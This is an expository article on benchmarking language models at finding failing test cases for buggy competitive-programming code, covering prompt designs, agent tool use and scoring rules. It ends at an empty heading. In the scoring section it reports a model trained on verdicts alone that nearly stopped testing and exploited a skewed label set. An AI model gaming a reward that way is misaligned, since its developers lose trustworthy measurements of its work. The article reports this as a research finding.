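# Using language models to find failing test cases for buggy code: prompt designs and their evaluation

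## What a failing test case is and how language models are asked for one

A failing test case is an input that a program should handle but for which it gives a wrong result. Programmers look for one when they suspect a fault, because it proves that the fault exists and gives them a starting point for debugging. In the past few years, researchers have begun to measure how well large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can find failing test cases. They give the model a program they know to be wrong, usually with a statement of what the program should do, and ask for an input that exposes the error. Most of the programs come from programming contests.

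A small example shows what counts. Suppose a problem asks for the largest sum of a non-empty run of consecutive numbers in a list, and promises that the list will hold between 1 and 100 whole numbers, each from −1000 to 1000. Someone submits this:

```
numbers = list(map(int, input().split()))
best = 0
current = 0
for n in numbers:
    current = max(current + n, n)
    best = max(best, current)
print(best)
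```

The program reads the list once. `current` holds the largest sum of any run that ends at the present number, and `best` holds the largest sum so far. The mistake is that `best` starts at 0, which may not be the sum of any run in the list. On the input "2 -1 3", the program correctly prints 4, the sum of the whole list. The input "-3 -1" is a failing test case because the possible sums are −3, −1 and −4, so the program should print −1, but it prints 0. An empty list also makes the program print 0, but it is not a failing test case because the problem requires at least one number and defines no correct answer for an empty list.

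This program gives a wrong answer exactly when every number in the list is negative. If each number has an even chance of being negative, half of all one-number lists expose the fault, but only one in 1,024 ten-number lists does. Random guessing can therefore work well or badly on the same bug, depending on the length of the lists guessed. The input "2 -1 3" runs every line of the code without exposing the fault. Coverage, the share of a program's code that a set of tests executes, is a common measure of test quality, but a poor one for finding failing test cases.

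*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the task as refuting a claim. The claim is that every input x that meets conditions H also satisfies a proposition P, written H(x) ⇒ P(x). A counterexample is an input x∗ for which H(x∗) is true and P(x∗) is false. For a contest program A, H(x) means that x obeys the format and limits in the problem statement, and P(x) means that A gives the right output on x. A validator script checks H. To check P, the evaluators run both A and a reference solution A∗ that they accept as correct, and see whether A(x∗) ≠ A∗(x∗). This comparison is reliable only when each input has a single right output, so Sinha and colleagues left out problems that allow several.

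"-3 -1" satisfies H and violates P, "2 -1 3" satisfies both, and the empty list violates H, so P does not apply. A single counterexample shows that a program is incorrect, but the program may still be incorrect if a model fails to find one.

Finding a failing test case requires valid inputs, unlike fuzzing, in which testers run software on random or malformed data and watch for crashes. It also differs from reproducing a reported failure. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes that task from discovering an unknown defect, because a bug report contains information that the discoverer lacks.

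### Why the ability matters

The most direct use of a failing test case is debugging. *VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on finding failing test cases for model-written programs and repairing those programs. When a model's own test exposed the fault, its repair was as good as or better than one guided by a test supplied from outside. When the test missed the fault, the repair was worse than with no test, evidently because the test misdirected it.

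Checking code that a model has written is a closely related and growing use. Ma (2026) observes in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* that people without the expertise to validate software now depend on AI-generated code. They need a way to find out that the code is wrong before their customers do.

Sinha and colleagues add a longer-term reason. Some proposals for keeping advanced AI under control have one model help people oversee the work of another, and an overseer that cannot find mistakes is of little use. For this purpose, a failing test case has an advantage over a model's opinion alone that some code is faulty, because anyone can run the test. A person who could not follow the seven lines above can still run them on "-3 -1" and see that the output is 0, but they also need to know that 0 is wrong.

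### The oracle problem

In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether a program's output is right, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of getting a reliable one. In the standard survey, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues point out that nearly four decades of research on generating test inputs automatically had done nothing to settle what the program should print on those inputs. They define a "ground truth" oracle as one that always gives the right answer, and concede that nobody has one except in trivial cases.

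The largest-sum problem has been easy to solve by hand so far because the lists were short. A list of 100 numbers contains 5,050 runs, too many to add up that way. For a hard contest problem, working out the right output for an interesting input can amount to solving the problem.

Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, suggest asking what justifies any oracle's verdict. A tester could rely on the program itself, running it and recording what it prints as the expected result. This is a reasonable way to catch later changes, but it can't catch a bug already there: the test would pair "-3 -1" with 0, and the buggy program would pass. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which language models tended to make this error, writing expected results that followed what the code did instead of what its programmers intended.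 *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) distinguishes triggering a fault from detecting it. A test triggers a fault if the faulty program's output differs from the correct program's, and detects it only if the oracle then flags the output as wrong. The test that pairs "-3 -1" with 0 triggers the fault but does not detect it.

A tester could also point to a second program that does the same job. Mughal and Bilal rate this evidence by how independent the second program is. An implementation that someone else developed separately is stronger evidence than agreement among several versions from one model, which may all share a misunderstanding. Research on failing test cases mostly uses the stronger kind, a reference solution that the evaluators withhold from the model. Even a reference solution is not ground truth. Bansal and colleagues call theirs "silver" because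 each has passed every official test but those tests may have gaps.

Evaluators who have a reference solution can ask the model for only an input and compute the correct output themselves. Bansal and colleagues ask the model for both the input and its correct output. The model faces the oracle problem in both versions, because the usual prompts don't give it a reference solution. It has to determine on its own that 0 is the wrong output for the input "-3 -1".

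### Programming contests, ratings and hacking

Competitive programming readily provides reference solutions and nearly everything else this research needs. The main source is Codeforces, a website that runs timed contests. Each problem comes with an exact statement of the input format and limits. Contestants submit many wrong programs, and the problem's writers publish a correct solution afterwards. The site does not show in full the larger tests that a submission failed, so a model cannot look up the answer.

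Codeforces also rates people and problems on one scale. When the site's founder, who posts as MikeMirzayanov, introduced problem ratings in 2018, he explained that a contestant has about an even chance of solving a problem with the same rating during a round. The chance rises to about 0.75 for a problem rated 200 points below the contestant, and to 0.9 for one rated 400 points below. These figures match the Elo formula from chess, which gives a player rated r a probability of 1 / (1 + 10^((p − r)/400)) of solving a problem rated p. Problem ratings run from 800 to 3500. Researchers can use these ratings to estimate how many problems in a set a model could solve, and then compare that with how many wrong solutions it can find failing test cases for.

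The most relevant feature of Codeforces is hacking, which means finding a test that a rival's program fails. During a contest, the site judges submissions on only a few tests, called pretests. According to an early version of the site's rules, there are 2 to 10 pretests, and they usually omit the largest inputs and tricky special cases. The largest-sum program would pass any set of pretests in which every list had at least one non-negative number.

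A contestant who has passed the pretests on a problem may lock it, giving up the right to resubmit, and then read the solutions of others in the same "room" of about 40 people. To hack one of these solutions, the contestant proposes a test by typing it in or supplying a program that generates it, according to the full rules MikeMirzayanov posted. The system checks the test against the problem's limits and, if it is valid, runs the targeted solution on it. A successful hack earns 100 points and an unsuccessful one loses 50. Researchers now give language models nearly the same task, without the points. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) bases its one-input-per-program exercise on the hacking phase, and *CodeHacker* (2026) has the model attack submitted solutions.

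People attempt the same task when they hack, and *Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025) contains data on 1,002,339 of their attempts. Roughly four in ten succeeded, most of them by making the target program print a wrong answer and most of the rest by making it run too slowly. In another 15.4%, the proposed input broke the problem's limits, so people produce invalid inputs too. The success rate should not serve as a human baseline, because hackers choose their targets, the penalty discourages attempts that are unlikely to succeed, and some of the programs they attack are correct.

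One drawback of using contest programs for research is that, unlike most working software, they are short, self-contained and written to an exact problem statement.

### Ways of putting the task to a model

The simplest approach is a zero-shot prompt, which contains instructions and the task but no solved examples. For the largest-sum program, it would give the problem statement and the seven lines of code, and ask for a valid input on which the code fails. A few-shot prompt puts solved examples before the same request. Here, these would be other buggy programs, each with an input that makes it fail and perhaps an explanation. The terms go back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on OpenAI's GPT-3, where few-shot prompts typically had 10 to 100 examples. Studies of failing test cases use far fewer, because each example's problem statement and program take up a lot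 of space. Neither kind of prompt involves further training, since the examples only change the model's input.

Chain of thought means having the model write out intermediate steps before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) prompted models with worked examples that included the steps, and found large gains on arithmetic and other reasoning problems. An instruction such as "Let's think step by step" can be enough without examples, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023). Developers have since trained reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, to produce long chains of thought without being asked, so the distinction between prompts with and without chain of thought largely no longer applies to them.

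A model that only writes text has to trace the buggy program without running it, and can make mistakes. With tool use, it doesn't have to. The model issues a command, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes into the text that the model reads next. For this task, the tool is usually a place to run code. A tool-using agent can try the buggy program on several inputs, add print statements to it, or rewrite part of it and compare the results.

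*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), short for reasoning and acting, organises such a session as a repeated cycle of thought, action and observation. A thought is free text that changes nothing outside the model's own context, an action is sent to the tool, and an observation is what the tool returns. On the largest-sum program, the model might write that `best` starts at 0 and that a list of negative numbers could produce a wrong output. It would then run the program on "-3 -1", read the output 0, reason that the largest sum is −1, from taking −1 alone, and submit the input. The tool gives the model the program's output, but the model still has to work out the correct answer itself or write a second program to compute it.

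Yao and colleagues tested ReAct with Google's PaLM-540B, an early large model. Their tasks included answering questions with a Wikipedia search tool, but none involved buggy code. On HotpotQA, whose questions draw on two or more Wikipedia passages, ReAct got 27.4% right, compared with 25.7% for acting without written thoughts and 29.4% for chain of thought without a tool. On Fever, a set of claims to verify, ReAct got 60.9%, compared with 58.9% for acting alone and 56.3% for chain of thought. The differences are modest, and the model sometimes got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions.

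The original prompts also contained demonstrations, which were handwritten examples of whole sessions, and these may have contributed more to performance than the alternation did. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) examined planning tasks such as the household text game AlfWorld and attributed the performance to how closely the demonstrations resembled the task at hand. Changes as small as substituting synonyms could reduce it. It is therefore worth testing separately whether a demonstration helps a model find failing test cases, and Sinha and colleagues ran their ReAct agent with and without one.

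## How success is scored

A computer can check a proposed failing test case within seconds. But studies count different things as success, so a score of 50% in one can be a greater achievement than 90% in another.

### From a model's answer to a result

Sinha and colleagues ask the model for an input generator, a program that prints the test input. The generator can print one fixed line, such as "-3 -1" for the largest-sum program, or build an input too long for the model to write out. The evaluators run the generator, which has one minute to finish, and then run the validator on the generator's output. If the validator rejects the input, the attempt fails. Otherwise, they check whether the buggy program and the reference solution print different outputs.

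Studies differ in which kinds of failure they count. Sinha and colleagues chose only programs that had given wrong answers. They let each program run for 30 seconds, well above the average contest limit of 2.4 seconds, so that slowness would rarely affect the result. *Can LLMs Generate Reliable Test Case Generators?* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also counts crashes and overruns of the time limit, and *CodeHacker* adds excessive memory use. The choice affects scores because slowness seems harder for models to provoke. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, the 2025 model Qwen3-32B exposed 52.2% of the programs that gave wrong answers, but only 21.2% of those that were too slow.

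Scoring only the model's verdict on whether a program is right or wrong is simpler but easy to exploit, as Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond the Verdict*. If every program in a collection is wrong, a model that always answers "wrong" scores 100%. They also trained a model on verdicts alone, using a set in which 85% of the programs were wrong. The model almost stopped testing the programs, going from 4.9 tool calls per attempt to less than one, and its accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. For their final model, Arbiter, they reserved most of the reward on wrong programs for finding an input that made the program fail.

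An input can also break a program by luck. Three competitive programmers checked 400 of Arbiter's written diagnoses. Arbiter's inputs broke the program in 71.6% of the cases with a correct diagnosis and 10.3% of those with an incorrect or empty one. A successful input is therefore good evidence, though not proof, that the model diagnosed the fault correctly.

### Four criteria for a complete test

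Bansal and colleagues ask for an expected output as well as an input, so an answer can be partly right. Write x for the input, y for the output the model predicts, B for the buggy program and S for the reference solution. They score each answer on four criteria:

- **Valid input:** the validator accepts x.
- **Valid input with correct output:** x is valid and S(x) = y.
- **Separating input:** x is valid and B(x) ≠ S(x).
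- **Complete separating test:** x is valid, S(x) = y and B(x) ≠ y.

A complete separating test meets all the other criteria, and every criterion requires a valid input. However, an input can separate the programs when the predicted output is wrong, and a correct prediction can accompany an input that doesn't separate them. Here are some possible answers for the largest-sum program:

| Input | Predicted output | Valid input | Valid input with correct output | Separating input | Complete separating test |
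|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty list | 0 | no | no | no | no |
| "2 -1 3" | 5 | yes | no | no | no |
| "2 -1 3" | 4 | yes | yes | no | no |
| "-3 -1" | −3 | yes | no | yes | no |
| "-3 -1" | −1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The answer that pairs "-3 -1" with an expected output of −3 is a failure. The buggy program prints 0 and fails this test, but the reference solution prints −1 and fails it too, so a programmer who trusted the test would reject correct programs. Studies of real software projects avoid counting such tests as successes by requiring a fail-to-pass test, one that fails on the buggy version and passes on the repaired one.

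Bansal and colleagues use the criteria to distinguish two weaknesses in models that produce many valid inputs. If few of those inputs separate the programs, the model has trouble working out where the buggy program goes wrong, and if few come with the correct output, it has trouble solving the problem for its own input. The choice of criterion can change the reported success rate considerably. Averaged over their twelve models, 86.4% of answers had a valid input, but only 61.3% were complete separating tests. When evaluators compute the correct output themselves, as Sinha and colleagues do, the success rate corresponds to the separating-input criterion.

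### One program or many

The plain success rate is the number of buggy programs for which the model finds a failing test case, divided by the number it attempts. The Fault Exposure Rate in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* is a success rate of this kind. The model reads the problem statement and one wrong program f, and writes one input t for it. If e(f, t) is 1 when the input exposes the fault and 0 otherwise, the rate over a set F of wrong programs is

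Fault Exposure Rate = (1/|F|) × Σ e(f, t), summed over the programs f in F.

The same benchmark also reports Cov@N. Here the model sees only the problem statement, writes N inputs, and gets credit for every wrong program that at least one of them catches. If F(t) is the set of wrong programs that input t catches, then

Cov@N = |F(t₁) ∪ F(t₂) ∪ … ∪ F(t_N)| / |F_total|.

"Cov" stands for coverage of wrong programs and has nothing to do with how much of a program's code the tests run.

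Suppose there are three wrong programs for the largest-sum problem. Program A starts `best` at 0, program B prints the sum of the whole list, and program C prints the largest single number. On "-3 -1", the correct answer is −1, which C prints, but A prints 0 and B prints −4. This input alone gives a Cov@1 of 2/3. On "2 -1 3", where the answer is 4, only C is wrong, because it prints 3. Together the two inputs give a Cov@2 of 3/3. Someone could write both inputs without reading any of the programs.

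Cov@N therefore rewards a varied set of inputs, whereas the Fault Exposure Rate rewards an input aimed at a particular mistake. Qwen3-32B scored much higher on the first measure, with a Cov@20 of 95.7% and a Fault Exposure Rate of 43.8%. Even its Cov@1 of 50.8% was higher than its Fault Exposure Rate. The Fault Exposure Rate used a selected subset of the wrong programs, which may have been harder to break, so the lower figure doesn't show that reading the code hurt the model.

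### Scores from several tries

A language model can give a different answer each time it receives the same prompt. Cao and colleagues take ten independent answers per program and report success@k, the chance that k of them, drawn at random, include at least one success. If c of n answers succeed,

success@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance of drawing only failures. With n = 10 and c = 3, success@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30. For k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five answers and 21 ways to choose five failures, so success@5 is 1 − 21/252 ≈ 0.917. The same model on the same program can thus score 30% or 92%, depending on k.

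The published score is an average over programs, and how much it rises with k depends on how the successes are spread among them. Suppose one model succeeds in all ten tries on one program and in none on another. Its average is 0.5 at both k = 1 and k = 5. A second model that succeeds in five of ten tries on each program also averages 0.5 at k = 1, but reaches 0.996 at k = 5. Cao and colleagues tested models including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, and found that most scored below 0.6 at k = 1 and improved markedly with more samples, which means the models could often find a failing test case, but not reliably.

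Deng and colleagues compute the same quantity from eight samples and call it Hack@k. They tested the 35-billion-parameter model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B without tools, with the ability to run code, and after the training that produced Arbiter. On every set of programs, Arbiter scored higher with one try than the original model without tools did with eight.

*CodeHacker* also allows several tries, but lets each one build on the previous one. The model generates an input, receives the result and generates another, up to a fixed limit. Its hack success rate is the share of programs that at least one input breaks.

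### What a retry gives away

A retry rule can raise a score by giving the model more chances, by giving it information, or both. For example, a guesser could submit a random one-number list without ever reading the largest-sum program. Each guess has a 50% chance of being negative and so exposing the fault. The table shows this guesser's chance of success under four rules.

| Rule | What the model learns from a failed try | Guesser's chance of success |
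|---|---|---|
| One submission | nothing | 50% |
| Resubmission only after an invalid input | the input broke a rule | 50% |
| Five independent samples, any of which may succeed | nothing | 97% |
| Up to five tries with a verdict after each | the program was right on that input, or the input was invalid | 97%, or 100% with one simple adjustment |

The 97% is 1 − (1/2)⁵. The simple adjustment is to try a negative number as soon as a non-negative one has failed.

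With independent samples, the model gets no feedback between tries, but the evaluators still use a reference solution, which an ordinary user doesn't have. They run every input through it and count a success if any one of them works. A programmer with ten candidate inputs would have to work out the correct output for each to know which, if any, exposed a fault. A high success@10 is therefore much more useful to someone who can check the candidates easily than to someone who has to check them by hand.

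Letting a model resubmit only after an invalid input reveals little, because the problem statement already gives the input format and limits. Sinha and colleagues allow their agents up to five such corrections, but no second chance after a valid input that the buggy program handles correctly. In the zero-shot runs, which had no corrections, 45 of DeepSeek-R1's 324 submissions failed validation, compared with none when the model worked as an agent. The agent could also run code before submitting, so the corrections may not explain the whole difference.

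A verdict after every failed try gives the model the most information. It shows whether the program was right on that input, which solves the oracle problem for that one case. The model can use these verdicts to narrow the search even if it can't solve the programming problem. Human hackers on Codeforces also get a verdict, but they lose points for each failed attempt. In *CodeHacker*, GPT-5-mini broke 51.4% of its target programs with the retry loop and 46.6% without it. Some of this gain probably came from correcting invalid inputs, as the paper suggests, so the difference doesn't isolate the value of the verdict.

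Deng and colleagues use the strictest rule for their main scores. The model may run its own tests, but it has no access to the validator or the reference solution, submits once per program, and never receives the result. A 50% score therefore means that the model's single submission worked for half the programs, whereas under the *CodeHacker* rule it means that the model broke half the programs at some point while getting help from the judge.

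### How a score can mislead

**Imperfect reference solutions.** A reference solution is only as reliable as the tests it has passed, and tests often miss errors. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a program that passed all of a benchmark's tests but contained a mistake that a model-generated input exposed. Hort and Moonen collected 288,617 successful hacks on 5,578 Codeforces problems that exposed errors the site's standard tests had missed, although they caution that some may have been easy because there were few initial tests. In CodeContests+, a large collection of contest problems with generated tests, the tests accepted about 15% of the wrong programs that *CodeHacker* examined. Adding inputs from CodeHacker's attacks reduced that share to about 4%.

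A faulty reference solution can make a score too low or too high. If the reference also started `best` at 0, both programs would print 0 on "-3 -1", and a model that submitted this failing test case would get no credit. If the reference had a different bug, a model could get credit for an input on which the buggy program was right. Running several accepted solutions reduces the risk. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* ran ten for each problem to make sure their outputs were identical. Deng and colleagues treat even an officially accepted program as wrong if it fails on a valid input.

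Some problems have several right answers. Suppose the largest-sum problem asked for the run itself instead of its sum. On "1 -1 1", the first number alone, the last number alone and the whole list would all be right, so two correct programs could print different answers. Comparing the outputs directly would show a failure where there was none. Most studies leave such problems out, which narrows what they test. Sinha and colleagues, for example, removed 152 of 647 problems because they allowed several outputs or required interaction with a grader. The alternative is to use a checker, a program that tests whether an output is acceptable. Deng and colleagues wrote checkers for the six of their 39 problems that needed one. Checkers can have bugs too, and *CodeHacker* repairs both its checkers and its validators before it attacks any program.

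A validator that is too strict rejects unusual but valid inputs, which are often the ones that expose a fault. One that is too loose allows inputs the program never had to handle to count as successes. Bansal and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to write their validators and confirmed that these accepted the official test inputs. This check can catch validators that are too strict but not ones that are too loose, because the official inputs are all supposed to be valid.

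Some studies use the reference solutions to judge validity. For general test generation, Cao and colleagues call an input valid if at least five accepted programs finish on it and give the same output. For inputs aimed at a particular wrong program, they describe a weaker check, which requires only one accepted program to run successfully. This check could easily let through the one-number list "-5000" in the largest-sum problem. The number is below the limit of −1000, but a correct program would still print −5000, and the buggy program would print 0.

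*CodeHacker* found signs of this effect in CodeContests+. On problems with several right answers, correcting the validator lowered the share of wrong programs caught from 82.18% to 82.08%, because some had been caught only by invalid inputs. The drop was tiny, but 99.66% of the collection's inputs were already valid. Only 71.41% were valid in the older CodeContests, so the distortion there could be larger.

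Wrong programs for the same problem often share a mistake, so a collection of them can contain too many easy bugs. Suppose 100 people submit wrong programs for the largest-sum problem, and 98 make program A's mistake, one makes B's and one makes C's. The single input "-3 -1" catches 99 of the programs, even though it misses one of the three kinds of mistake.

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, propose a way to remove the repetition. For each problem, they make a table with one row per wrong program and one column per official test, and enter 1 if the program fails the test and 0 if it passes. With three tests, the rows for A, B and C look like this:

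| Program | "-3 -1" | "2 -1 3" | "-2 5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: starts `best` at 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B: prints the sum of the whole list | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C: prints the largest single number | 0 | 1 | 0 |

They then compute the table's rank, the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others. Here the rank is 3, and adding the other 97 copies of A's row would not change it. They keep exactly as many wrong programs as the rank, so "-3 -1" now catches two out of three instead of 99 out of 100.

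The rank is also an upper bound on the number of tests needed. If we choose that many independent columns, every other column is a weighted sum of them. A program that passes all the chosen tests therefore passes all the others, and two programs that get the same results on the chosen tests also get the same results on the rest.

Usually several sets of rows meet the requirements. Luo and colleagues look for the set whose members overlap least. The overlap of two programs is the number of tests that both fail divided by the number that at least one fails. For A and B this is 1/2, and for C with either of them it is 0. Finding the best set is computationally infeasible for large tables, so their algorithm starts from a random set, swaps programs in and out as long as this lowers the average overlap, and repeats the process from many starting points. The resulting benchmark, TC-Bench, has 9,347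 wrong programs for 877 problems, less than 2% of the original submissions.

Using the reduced set lowered scores sharply. On a sample of 100 problems, Luo and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4, in its thinking mode, write generators for random and edge-case inputs. The tests caught nearly 100% of the full set of wrong programs but just over 50% of the reduced set. Choosing 20 wrong programs at random for each problem did not help, because common mistakes still dominated the sample. Choosing five that passed most of the tests gave lower scores but left out many kinds of mistake, since some problems had a rank close to 30. On the full benchmark, the best combination of model and method caught 63.0%.

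That figure shows that the choice of wrong programs can halve a score even when the model and its tests stay the same. It does not estimate how many everyday bugs the models would catch, because Luo and colleagues deliberately removed programs that failed more than 80% of the official tests, and problems with a rank below 5. Their method also distinguishes mistakes only by which official tests they fail, so it treats two different mistakes that fail the same tests as identical.

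Deng and colleagues report a smaller effect when the model reads each program it has to break. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model working without tools, broke 77.0% of the programs whose faults standard tests had exposed and 67.1% of those whose faults only a later hack had exposed.

### Code coverage as a substitute

Code coverage is easy to measure and doesn't require faulty programs, so many studies of test generation report it instead of bugs found. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, published in September 2026, tested whether coverage is a good substitute. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote Python programs for tasks from four benchmarks. The researchers collected 6,066 faulty programs, each of which failed fewer than 25% of the available tests, and used a language model to generate a separate pool of tests. They picked tests from the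 pool at random, keeping each one that increased coverage, until the selected tests matched the coverage of the whole pool. They did this 100 times per program.

One study selected tests using three measures. Statement coverage is the share of a program's statements that the tests run, and branch coverage is the share of outcomes of its yes-or-no decisions that they exercise. Mutation testing makes small artificial changes to the program and counts how many the tests detect. On average across models and benchmarks, the selected tests triggered 32.9% of the faults when chosen for statement coverage, 39.0% for branch coverage and 32.3% for mutation testing. They detected only 1% to 2% of them, because the expected outputs in the tests were usually wrong or too weak to flag the error.

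These percentages are low partly because the researchers kept only hard faults. In the full collection, the typical fault showed up on about a third of the tests. The comparison with random selection is stronger evidence against coverage, because both methods were tested on the same faults. For the same number of tests, choosing by coverage did little better than choosing at random, and on one benchmark it did no better. The paper cites a June 2026 study of real Python bugs that also found that high coverage does not guarantee strong fault detection.

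Coverage scores on contest problems can also be so high that they leave little room to tell a good tester from a poor one. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* notes that on TestEval, an earlier benchmark scored by line and branch coverage, even a small 6.7-billion-parameter model exceeded 90% and the best models came close to 100%. On the paper's own benchmark, which requires an input that exposes a given fault, the best model reached 43.8%. Its problems were also harder, so the change of measure doesn't account for the whole gap.

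## How zero-shot, few-shot and tool-using prompts are built

Sinha and colleagues used four main prompts on REFUTE, their benchmark of 324 buggy programs from Codeforces, and printed their prompts in an appendix. The zero-shot and few-shot prompts each get a single reply from the model. The other two set the model up as a tool-using agent, one with a demonstration and one without.

### The parts that all four prompts share

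Every prompt opens with the sentence "You are an expert at finding errors in code." The instructions then state that the model will receive a full description of the problem and a program that has a bug. The model's task is to find an input that follows the problem's format and limits and makes the program fail.

The prompts don't define "fails", though. They include each problem's time and memory limits, so a model could reasonably look for an input that makes the program too slow. For example, if the limit is two seconds and the program takes ten to print the right answer, Codeforces would reject the program. But the model would get no credit for that input on REFUTE, where only a wrong output counts.

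After the instructions, the prompt contains the task, which consists of the problem statement, the limits, the input and output formats, sample inputs with their correct outputs, any explanatory notes, and the buggy program. The median problem description is 1,018 characters long and the median buggy program is 1,962, so a typical task fits on a page or two. Seven of the programs are in Python and the rest are in C++.

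The model receives the correct output only for the sample inputs. These samples seldom expose the bug, since the median buggy program passed 17 official tests before failing one, but the model can use them to check its interpretation of the problem.

None of the four prompts contains the reference solution or the validator, so a model working on REFUTE has to extract the rules for a valid input from the problem statement. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes tests for contest problems using prompts that contain a correct solution and a validator. The paper found that including them made the model more likely to produce valid inputs.

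The model must reply in XML, a format that encloses each piece of text in a pair of labelled tags. One pair holds the reasoning, which should be concise, and another holds a program that prints the failing test case. Software can then pick out the program and run it. For the largest-sum program, a successful reply could look like this:

```
<reason>
best starts at 0, so a list of negative numbers gives 0
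instead of its largest element.
</reason>
<action>
<name>print_fail_case</name>
<code>
print(-3, -1)
</code>
<lang>Python 3</lang>
</action>
```

Even the zero-shot prompt makes the model write out some steps before it answers, because the reasoning comes first. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* measured the effect of writing out steps with two prompts that differed only in their last line, which was an instruction either to think step by step or to output only the test input. With models from 2024 and 2025, the step-by-step prompt exposed more faults. The instruction probably matters less for reasoning models, which work through steps without it.

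### Why the model answers with a program

Some failing test cases are too long for a model to write out. Suppose the largest-sum problem allowed up to 200,000 numbers, each as large as 100,000, and a C++ program kept the sum in an ordinary 32-bit integer. Such an integer can't hold anything above 2,147,483,647, so the program goes wrong only when a sum exceeds that. The shortest list that does this has 21,475 numbers and takes up about 150,000 characters. One line of Python prints it:

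```
print(*[100000] * 21475)
```

A failing test case may also need a particular structure. He and colleagues give the example of a problem that asks for the sum of the distances from every node in a tree, a network that branches from a single root, to that root. A naive program walks each path separately, which takes time proportional to n × d, where n is the number of nodes and d is the depth of the tree. In a randomly built tree, d grows only as the logarithm of n, so the program is fast enough. If each node has just one child, the tree is a chain, d is about as large as n, and the time grows as n². A random tree of any permitted size might not expose this fault, but a short loop can print a long chain. This fault is slowness, which REFUTE leaves out, but a program can also give wrong answers only on large inputs with a special shape.

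He and colleagues also observed that inputs are more often valid when a model writes a program to generate them than when it writes them directly. Their system used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for both methods. They measured the tests' precision, which is the share of correct programs among those that pass every test. On programs written by people, the directly written inputs gave a precision of 62.7%. Adding inputs from generators that drew random values, either within the problem's limits or for a chosen kind of output, raised it to 76.8%. Before writing a last group of generators, GPT-4o had to describe several flawed solutions and the situations in which they would fail. Adding inputs from these generators raised precision to 79.1%. Some of the gain may come from having more tests, because each extra test is another chance to catch a wrong program.

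*Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* instead uses prompts that require the model to write the test input itself, "not code to generate it", and to keep the input small because the model's output is limited. For most models the limit was 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), which is too few for the 21,475-number list. Restricting the models to small inputs probably helps explain why they exposed so few of the programs that were too slow, since slowness usually shows only on large inputs. It is also a reason not to compare the study's scores directly with those on REFUTE.

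An input generator can also let a model find a failing test case without knowing where the fault is. In many Codeforces problems, one input can contain many separate cases, as in 439 of the 500 problems in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* A generator could then print thousands of short lists in one input, which would count as a failing test case if the program got any of them wrong. Sinha and colleagues made such lucky successes less likely by removing programs that a random generator, written by a model that had not seen the code, could break within a minute.

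Asking for a program also creates new ways to fail, because the generator may crash, exceed its one-minute limit, or print the numbers in the wrong layout. With the zero-shot and few-shot prompts, the model can't run its generator to check for these problems. Sinha and colleagues say they tell the model about the one-minute limit, but the prompts in their appendix don't mention it.

### What the few-shot prompt adds

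The few-shot prompt repeats the zero-shot instructions word for word and adds three solved examples before the task. Each example has a problem, an incorrect program and an expert's explanation of the mistake. Sinha and colleagues chose the examples to illustrate different kinds of fault.

For the largest-sum program, the most helpful example would be another program that starts a running maximum at 0. Its explanation might lead the model to check starting values first. An example about integer overflow would help less with diagnosis, but it would still show how to turn a suspected fault into a valid input. There are only three examples, and the 324 programs cover dozens of algorithmic topics, so most programs will have a fault unlike any in the examples.

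The three examples also make the prompt much longer. If they are of typical length, they add about 9,000 characters to a task of about 3,000, not counting the explanations. More examples do not necessarily help. Yao and colleagues used six sample sessions in their HotpotQA prompt and three in their Fever prompt, and found that adding more did not improve results, though their model dates from 2022.

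The zero-shot and few-shot prompts are the most similar pair of the four, but the few-shot prompt adds both solved problems and an expert's reasoning about them. To separate the effects of these additions, researchers would need a third prompt with the same programs and failing test cases but no explanations.

### What the agent can do

Sinha and colleagues modelled the agent on how people usually look for bugs, by tinkering with a program and watching how it behaves. In each reply, the agent either runs code or submits its answer. To run code, it provides one program in Python or C++ and a second program that prints the input for the first. The tool returns the output and a status, which shows whether the program finished, crashed or ran out of time. If the code doesn't compile, the agent gets the compiler's error message.

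The agent may run any code it likes, within these limits:

- The agent can run code up to ten times, and must do so at least once.
- Each run can last 30 seconds.
- The tool cuts off the output after 2,000 characters.
- The agent can correct an invalid submission up to five times, with feedback on the error, but a valid one ends the session.

The printed instructions don't mention the 2,000-character cut-off, so an agent that prints every step of a long run could lose the line it needs and have to use another run to get it.

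The instructions also urge the agent to use the tool generously and to submit only when it is certain of its answer or has no runs left. The zero-shot prompt contains no such advice, which a model without the tool could follow only by thinking for longer. The agent must use the tool at least once, so a low score cannot be the result of ignoring it entirely.

### The sample session

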